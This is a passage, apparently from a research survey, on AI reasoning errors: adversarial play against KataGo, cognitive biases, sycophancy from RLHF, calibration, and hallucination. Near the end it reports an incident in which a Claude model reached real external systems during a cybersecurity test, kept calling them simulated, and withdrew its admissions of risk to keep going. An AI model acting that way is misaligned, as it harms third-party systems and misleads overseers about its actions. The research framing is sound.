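Another program found the flaw by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. Professionals and enthusiasts had by then used KataGo for about three years, apparently without anyone exploiting it. Its errors had been unpredictable in practice, but anyone who had seen the attacking program's games could easily predict them. A long record without obvious blunders is therefore weak evidence that a system has no blind spots, unless somebody has looked for them with suitable tools.

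Yudkowsky's self-correction argument still partly holds, because KataGo cannot read a paper about the ring attack or change its network during a game. A more general reasoner might read the paper once and avoid every ring from then on, as a human novice can. However, KataGo's closest equivalent to learning about its bias is extra training, and after that training it could still make new versions of the same mistake. Developers therefore cannot assume that showing a system examples of its errors will correct all errors of that kind.

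The language model results support a weaker prediction, that models will make more mistakes on questions about pictures than on questions about text. Someone who knows this can check the answers about pictures first, but the results don't show which answers are wrong or what the right ones are.

### Attack and ordinary use

An attacker can run into a system's mistakes far more often than an ordinary user does. Suppose a Go program misjudges a type of position that comes up once in 10,000 normal games. Someone who uses the program to review their own games will probably never see the mistake, but an opponent who can steer play towards that position may see it in every game. The program would therefore be a bad choice for a match with money at stake, despite its low error rate in normal games.

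In the chess experiments, the number of failures found depended on how the researchers looked for them. When Fluri and colleagues swapped the colours in 400,000 positions from a database of real games, Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.25 in only about 0.01% of cases. The rate was 0.6% in the artificial positions without pawns. They then repeatedly altered positions and kept the ones with the largest discrepancies, which found up to nine times as many failures as picking positions at random.

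Conditions also favoured the attack on KataGo, because the attacker could practise without limit against an exact copy of its target, and the target did not change in response. The attack applied Putnam's method for defeating a predictor to a real program. A developer could make such an attack harder by keeping the system private or updating it often. Secrecy gives limited protection, though, because a trick learned from one program may work on others, as the ring attack did.

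Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite: attackers can only make legal moves, the programs play far better than people, and they train by competing. If developers cannot remove a known flaw from Go programs, they will probably find it harder to remove flaws from systems that accept any text or picture.

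Many everyday uses fall between cooperative use and deliberate attack. When a company screens job applications with a language model, applicants can test dozens of versions of a letter on a similar model. People can also select for a system's errors by accident. Someone who asks a system to rate 10,000 business plans and adopts the top-rated one is much more likely to end up with a plan the system overrates than someone who asks about a single plan.

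## Human biases in language models, and whether longer thinking removes them

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may also learn people's reasoning errors. Early tests suggested that they do. When Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic psychology puzzles to GPT-3, a model from 2020, it made several human-like mistakes, including the one in the Linda problem. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten questions about beliefs correctly, while its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten. But on six questions about preferences, such as choosing between a sure $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000, more advanced models tended to give more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave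 the typical human answer to one of the six, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus to four.

### Better reasoning or familiar puzzles

The Linda problem appears in so many books and web pages that a model could get it right from memory. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested models from eight companies, each with and without a chain of thought, on 70 probability problems. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises but only 59% on 20 problems with a tempting wrong answer. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84% on those 20. Almost all the models solved famous paradoxes nearly perfectly, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same mathematics with a new story.

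An altered version of the Monty Hall problem shows how memory can mislead. In the original, a contestant who wants a car picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep, and the contestant then has a better chance of winning by switching. In the altered version, the contestant wants a "golden" sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host randomly opens one of the unpicked doors that hide a sheep, and the ordinary sheep appears.

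In 600 such games, the contestant would pick the golden sheep, the car and the ordinary sheep 200 times each. The host always reveals the ordinary sheep when the contestant has the golden one, does so in about 100 of the 200 games when the contestant has the car, and cannot do so when the contestant has the ordinary sheep. The ordinary sheep is therefore revealed in about 300 games, and in 200 of those the contestant already has the golden one. The contestant should stay, but several models gave the famous answer, which is to switch.

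Familiarity seems to explain only part of the improvement on classic tests. Rewriting a problem with a new story can make it harder for any reader, and some of the stronger models still recognised the original. A chain of thought also helped much more on problems with a tempting wrong answer than on textbook ones, which memory alone would not explain.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found similar results with 24 newly written scenarios that work like the virus test, where people forget how rare the disease is. All the models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, came very close to the exact answers. The scenarios were new to them, though their training data surely included the formula. Even the small Qwen3-8B did well when the problem stated the numbers plainly. When Jhang put similar numbers into a story, Qwen3-8B's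 answers were off by 30 percentage points on average, although that test had only four problems.

### Where the biases come from

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces these biases to the text models learn from, the design of their networks, and training on human approval.

The evidence for the first source comes from an experiment by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two models with different pretraining (the first stage of training, on a huge body of text) and trained each on the other's set of example instructions and answers. They measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction examples, so most of the pattern was already there after pretraining. The models were small, with 7 and 11 billion parameters (adjustable connection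 strengths), but a check on two other models of similar size gave similar results.

The network's design can favour some positions in a text regardless of what the words there mean. In most language models, each word can draw only on itself and the words before it. Suppose each word of a three-word sentence draws equally on all the words available to it. After one layer, the third word's representation comes equally from all three words. After two layers, 61% of it comes from the first word, 28% from the second and 11% from the third. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that this tilt towards the beginning grows with every layer.

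Other parts of the network have the opposite effect. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), the combined result is often U-shaped, so the beginning and end of a text count for more than the middle. A model comparing two job candidates may therefore favour one because of the order in which their names appear.

Training on human approval can add a bias towards agreement. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second program to predict those preferences as a numerical reward, and adjust the model towards answers with high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process, in which

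new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and people like agreement enough that training doubles the weight of those answers relative to the rest. Their share rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If *β* doubles, their weight quadruples instead and their share reaches 50%. Strong training can therefore turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a large effect. The effect is tiny if the model almost never endorsed the false belief before training.

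### Kraishan's test of longer thinking

If a model's chain of thought overrides mistaken first impressions, as slow reasoning can in people, its biases should shrink as it thinks longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this prediction on 30 short workplace decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with a cue that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. Seven models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered each version ten times at each setting, making 12,350 calls in total. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a sibling that does not reason at length or, for GPT-5.1, with the same model with reasoning switched off.

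The answers were options on a numbered scale, and the bias score measures how far the cue moved the average choice:

*s* = *k* × (average option with the cue − average option without it) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options, and *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. One anchoring question in the collection Kraishan drew on asks what share of a budget to allocate. The version with the cue begins by asking whether the share will be more than 74%. Suppose there are 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the average choice is option 6 (50%) without the cue and 7.6 (66%) with it. The score is then 1.6/10 = +0.16.

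Reasoning models were no less biased on average than their non-reasoning siblings. Their bias scores, which ignore the direction of the shift, averaged 0.031 higher, or about a third of one option on an 11-point scale. If reasoning had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 16% of the time (*p* = .157), so the result does not show that reasoning makes bias worse. Any reduction in bias is probably small. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so even its lower end is a reduction of only 0.010, and the siblings in three of the four families had average scores between 0.24 and 0.29.

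Allowing a model to reason for longer did not reliably reduce its bias either. Claude Haiku 4.5 provided the best test, because its reasoning rose from none to an average of 620 tokens (words or pieces of words) as Kraishan raised the limit. Its score stayed flat. The other models' reasoning hardly changed in length with the limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whenever its reasoning was on, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit.

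The direction of the shifts was more surprising. Only anchoring ran the way it does in people.

| Bias | Typical pattern in people | Average score | Shift in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | +0.163 | Same direction as people |
| Framing | A choice changes between gain and loss wording | −0.336 | Opposite direction |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven models, but uneven across questions |
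| Confirmation bias | Evidence for an existing view gets more weight | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment keeps a failing project going | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven, but not statistically reliable |
| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more likely | −0.035 | No clear effect |

The negative scores make the main comparison harder to interpret. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised the average payoff would also get a strongly negative score on the loss aversion questions. A model that calculated better could therefore get a larger "bias" score. So the finding that reasoning models are no less biased depends partly on counting some defensible answers as errors.

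Anchoring is a clearer case of bias, although a manager who hears "more than 74%?" might reasonably take the number as a hint. Every model showed anchoring, with effects ranging from +0.11 in Qwen3's reasoning version to +0.20 in Claude without reasoning. There were only five anchoring questions, so that gap is weak evidence that reasoning helped.

Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .057). The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, so even if the reduction is real, most of the anchoring remains.

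The study has too few questions per bias to support strong conclusions about any one bias. The models it tested also thought only briefly, averaging no more than about 3,400 tokens in any setting, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Evidence that scale and reasoning help

Results from larger studies conflict on whether bigger models are less biased. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covered 45 models and found that those with more than 32 billion parameters were up to 39.5% less susceptible to bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the source of Kraishan's questions, tested 20 models and found no clear link between bias and either size or general ability.

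Model size helped more clearly in a test of everyday probability words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions such as whether it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will both be at the party, given that each will probably be there. The answer is no. If each has a 60% chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is 36%.

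Many models leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question, so Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions where the correct answer was "yes" or on those where it was "no", whichever was lower. Only nine models beat the 50% expected from guessing. The lean tended to shrink with model size in three of four model families, but grew in the fourth. In plainly worded questions, the smallest Gemma 4 model accepted 45% of valid inferences and rejected 99% of invalid ones, while the largest got 98% of both kinds right.

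Some of the failures may come from ambiguous English. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that began "Does it not follow that", which can sound like an invitation to say yes. The researchers switched off chain-of-thought reasoning wherever they could, so the results concern model size and provide little evidence about longer reasoning.

The strongest evidence that reasoning reduces bias comes from gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between options with stated payoffs and probabilities. The order of the options and their wording as gains or losses hardly affected the choices of the leading reasoning models, including two that Kraishan also tested. These models' choices correlated between .86 and 1 with those of an ideal agent that maximises its average payoff. The correlation was below .5 for conversational models, which do not reason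 at length, and .14 for people.

Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and linked the difference to training in mathematical reasoning. The test used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to be hard for people. When the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs, most of the open reasoning models moved well away from the ideal, though the leading ones moved less.

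These results may look so different from Kraishan's because of how the questions were presented. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated odds, and the result is the same however the choice is worded. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports framing effects in GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, when choices were presented as stories. When the same choices were presented as pure mathematics, both models answered every time that the options were equal.

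Reasoning has also reduced anchoring in at least one setting. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes simulated price negotiations in which two reasoning models playing the buyer resisted a seller's opening price better when the instructions warned them about the tactic. One of them, QwQ, also did so without the warning.

The newest models show little anchoring on questions of fact. Jhang gave models a number that was either 1.5 times the correct answer or the correct answer divided by 1.5, and told them it came from an unrelated random number generator. Qwen3-8B followed the number almost completely, and its estimates after the high number were about 2.2 times those after the low one. The effect was small in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

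The anchors in these questions were easier to resist than Kraishan's for two reasons. Jhang labelled the number as irrelevant, and GPT-6.1 Sol already knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring test for it. A model deciding how much of a budget to allocate, by contrast, has no stored answer to recall. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted an anchor when they were confident and were swayed when they were unsure, whether or not their original answers were right.

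Jhang also ran a version of the Linda test with each statement in a separate conversation. The newest models rated the conjunction 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, relative to its less likely part, than when they rated the statements together. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed almost the same gap at its low and high reasoning settings. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at its high setting still rated the conjunction as less likely than its part, as the rule requires. Presentation had a small effect on these models, far less than it had on the students who read about Linda.

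### When thinking corrects a first impression

Further reasoning cannot correct an answer if the model has already settled on it and later steps do not change it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked how likely several reasoning models were to give each answer after every step. The models typically jumped to a stable answer well before they finished, and the remaining steps did not change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

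Settling on an answer early is harmless when the answer is right, and many errors arise in other ways. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that about a third of a small model's wrong answers to questions about pictures were settled by the midpoint of its reasoning. In the other two-thirds, the model could still have reached a different answer.

A model sometimes seems to make a choice before it does any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often tell from a model's internal activity, before it wrote a word, whether it would use a tool such as a search engine. When they altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite choice, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model's written reasoning often justified the new choice.

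Models also sometimes keep their first answer when new evidence should change it. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on rules that have exceptions, as when someone learns that a bird is a penguin and should stop assuming that it flies. GPT-5.1 kept its original answer in 43% of the conversations where the right answer had changed, while the smaller GPT-5-mini did so in only 2%.

Extra thinking seems to correct an error when it produces a result that can contradict the first answer. Counting the cases in the sheep problem gives 200 out of 300, which is incompatible with switching. Calculating a gamble's average payoff shows that the gain and loss versions are the same. In terms of Stanovich's three steps, the model has learned the rule, and the form of the question prompts it to apply it.

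The budget question offers no such check. A model can give sensible reasons for allocating 66% as easily as for 50%, and those reasons may not reveal that the number 74 influenced its choice. Longer thinking is then likely to produce a longer defence of the same answer. A persuasive mistake in the question can have a similar effect even when the answer can be calculated. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their problems, along with another model's argument for it, accuracy fell by 34% on average, and a chain of thought did not clearly protect against the error.

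For judgements like the budget question, changing what the model reads is more promising than having it think longer. The simplest way to keep the 74% from influencing the answer is to leave it out. Someone who suspects that a detail is influencing a model can also ask the question several times with the detail and several times without it, in separate conversations. The gap between the average answers measures the influence, even if nobody knows what the right allocation is.

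## How capable systems come to be confidently wrong

A system's mistakes do less harm if it is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Several studies from 2026 compared the confidence of leading language models with their results, one of them on mathematical problems that were still unsolved.

### Forecasts for a hundred open problems

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model had to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and give a probability of success for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight that turned out to be already solved and five with faulty wording.

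The forecasts for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, and a proof-checking program confirmed them. That is an impressive number of new results, but a sixth of what the forecasts implied.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
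| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of problems in each band:

(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 44.64 / 87 = 0.513

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0. But so would someone who gave every problem here a 10.3% chance, because 9 out of 87 is 10.3%, and those forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which problems to try.

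The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast *p* and its outcome *y*, which is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the model solves the problem and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Forecasters can expect their best score if they state the probability they believe. The model scored 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by forecasting 50% every time, and about 0.093 by forecasting 10.3% every time.

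Ranking accuracy, usually called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.714. Nine solved and 78 unsolved problems make 702 pairs, so this is equivalent to ordering about 501 of them correctly.

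### Wrong numbers in a useful order

The ranking was useful even though the probabilities were far too high. Dividing every forecast by six would have cut the calibration error from 0.513 to about 0.065 without changing the ranking. A mathematician, as an outsider, could work out a correction like this from one batch of problems and apply it to the next, provided the two batches were similar. Dawid's coherent forecaster could not correct her own forecasts this way.

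The model's ranking of the problems is also useful to someone who never corrects its probabilities. The model gave 17 problems a chance of 75% or more and solved four of them (23.5%). It solved five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have picked about two of the nine solved ones at random, compared with four by following the ranking.

The evidence for the ranking is weaker than it looks from these figures. Five of the nine solutions came from two lines of argument, each of which solved a group of related problems. Khaitan and colleagues also did not control how much effort the model put into each problem, so it may have solved more of the problems it rated highly partly because it worked harder on them.

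The model was overconfident partly because it repeatedly treated a plausible first step as if it were most of a proof. For example, it gave itself an 85% chance of settling a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It showed that the conjecture depended on whether two quantities had the right signs, but it could not prove that they did. Mathematicians make this mistake too, and sometimes spend years on the remaining step.

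The way the model chose the problems probably made it look worse as well. Suppose a forecaster's estimates are too high about as often as too low. If she lists only the problems she gives at least a 50% chance, the list will include many she overestimated and leave out many she underestimated. The error of 0.513 therefore measures the model's judgement of problems it had picked as promising, and its judgement of a random set could be better.

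### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models also state falsehoods about simple facts, fluently and with no sign of doubt. Researchers call these hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model's reasoning error was naming a date without evidence, not lacking the information.

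They trace such errors to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text. For statistical reasons, this produces some false statements even if the text contains no mistakes.

The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, 20 of which are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further statements about birthdays would concern people whose birthdays are not in that text. A model that imitates the text will still give a date for these people, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from pretraining should therefore get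 at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same reasoning predicts few errors about the capitals of countries, which appear in the text many times.

A more general result connects writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can be used to sort statements into true and false, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that wrote only true statements would therefore also be good at sorting. For a test in which half the statements are true and half are false, the proof gives roughly

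error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so a system sorting them can only guess when a person is missing from the training text, and it gets about half wrong. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100% for writing such birthdays, which fits the fact that 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Other falsehoods come from a model that is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models read text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Longer reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it cannot recover someone's birthday if the model never learned it.

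A system can still avoid hallucinations. For example, a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

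### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, guessing raises the model's expected score however small its chance of being right.

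A penalty for wrong answers can make declining better than guessing. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and declining earns zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Answering is better than declining only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of a 30% guess |
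|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | above 20% | 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 |
| 3 | above 75% | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 |
| 9 | above 90% | 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.0 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such tests to compare and select models, so a model that guesses confidently can look better than one that answers "I don't know".

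In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions. They then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Judging from the published scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably prefer the version with the safeguard, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

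The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when mistakes are harmless and decline when they are serious. In their experiment, the models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four still scored below zero. They would have done better by declining every question.

This last result suggests that test grading is only part of the explanation. The models had been given the rules and still answered too often, perhaps because they could not identify their weak answers, or because earlier training had reinforced guessing. Some evidence suggests that later training makes calibration worse. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, which rewards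 preferred outputs.

### Whether more capable models are better calibrated

Some evidence suggests that calibration improves with capability. In *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. Some questions required arithmetic or picturing how objects move. Others asked for details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, or the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

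Picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 with a standard amount and 0.121 with a lot. But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models.

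The scores may exaggerate how much calibration itself improves, because the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores a worse 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's calibration can improve without the model getting better at recognising when it might be wrong. The small models it tested typically stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, whatever their size. Larger ones were better calibrated only because they got more answers right, which brought their accuracy closer to their nearly constant confidence. This calibration can disappear when the questions get harder. If a model always states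 90% confidence and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on a new set of questions, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.3.

The leading models of July 2026 seemed to have a better sense of how often they were right, at least in one test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed models 198 portraits and asked whether each was a real photograph or AI-generated. Most of the 14 models tested in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points. Four weeks later, the researchers tested five new models. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its 92.8% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

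These two models were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by 8.5 and 9.3 points. For most of the June models the difference was under two points, so their confidence was almost no help in deciding which answers to check. The July leaders had Brier scores of 0.073 and 0.070, compared with 0.098 for the best model in June.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still make a systematic error. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait but labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Someone using it to screen genuine photographs would see far more mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests.

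### Confident errors on harder tasks

Models did worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. When the documents they needed were mixed in with many irrelevant ones, accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower than when the models received only the needed documents. Under the study's original grading, the models stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%) in this harder version. The share was about half under a revised grading, which accepted some answers that the first had wrongly rejected.

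Neither figure proves that the models were badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence gets about 100 of them wrong, each with 90% confidence. As models get better, a larger share of their mistakes will be confident ones, because most of their answers will be confident. Comparing confidence with accuracy gives better evidence of poor calibration. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right.

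Confidence can be useless as a guide to accuracy when a question contains misleading clues. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee chose texts that go against stereotype. The teenager's was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was a casual remark about hockey tickets. Three models did no better than chance, though their average stated confidence ranged from 73% to 88%. Five of the six were no more likely to be right when they were more confident. The study used only three texts, so it cannot show how often this happens. Its results resemble those for the bat-and-ball problem, which seemed easiest to the people who got it wrong.

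GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 appear in several of these studies, and their calibration varied greatly between tasks. The table gives each model's average confidence, followed by the share of answers it got right.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising AI portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 93%, 93% | 83%, 89% |
| Matching texts to writers (Lee) | 64%, 63% | 67%, 94% |
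| Finding buried evidence, answers with confidence of 90 or more (Sánchez) | 98%, 81% | 94%, 89% |
| Solving open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | 62%, 10% (Ultra version) | not tested |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on two tasks and badly overconfident on the others. Good calibration on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. The small-model study found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, whose confidence needed almost no correction on one set of questions but a very large correction on a set that invites common misconceptions.

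In these studies, the best models of 2026 can state useful probabilities on some tasks, which many earlier models could not. But their stated confidence seems least reliable on long or unusual problems, where people have the most reason to ask for it.

### Doubt that does not show in the wording

Most users never ask for a probability, so they judge an answer's reliability partly by how sure it sounds. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied whether the wording of ordinary answers reveals which ones are wrong. They gave five openly available models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing an essential detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

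The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer only about a third of the time. When they answered, their error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged even less often when they were right (11.1% of answers), but the wording was still a poor guide to errors, with an AUROC of 0.56.

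The study's title makes the wrong answers sound more emphatic than they were. Nearly all the unhedged wrong answers were plain or mildly qualified statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and kept the models' reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The models were well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

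Even so, the leading models may have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 one-sentence explanations from their 19 models, and essentially none expressed uncertainty or mentioned a hunch. Of the people who judged the same portraits, 49.1% said they had relied partly on feeling or intuition. The July leaders' numerical confidence helped show which answers were likely to be wrong, but a reader who saw only their explanations would have missed this information.

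Sánchez came across a similar case while using Claude Fable 5 to help prepare the paper. The model copied tables of results correctly but, in the same confident tone, made three false claims about how the study worked. Sánchez noticed only because the claims did not fit together. Someone who checked the numbers and found them right might easily have trusted the rest.

### Agents that explain away evidence

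During a long task, a model can also hold on to a false belief while the evidence against it builds up. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the test itself, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the copies saw each piece without the instructions that made a simulation seem likely. But those instructions don't explain why the model acknowledged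 the risk less often as the test went on. Anthropic replayed the test and paused it to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility, but for much of the later part almost none did. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it resembles myside bias in people, since the model interpreted new evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The company could not find a single cause in the model's training, but it found the behaviour less often in its newer models.

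## Whether the remaining errors are random or shared between models

People who doubt a model's answer often ask it again or ask a different model. Asking again helps if the error was random, since random errors largely average out, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time. Asking a different model does not help if it shares the mistake. Research on recent models suggests that a single model's errors on long tasks vary a lot between attempts, but that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

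### Measuring how inconsistent a model's errors are

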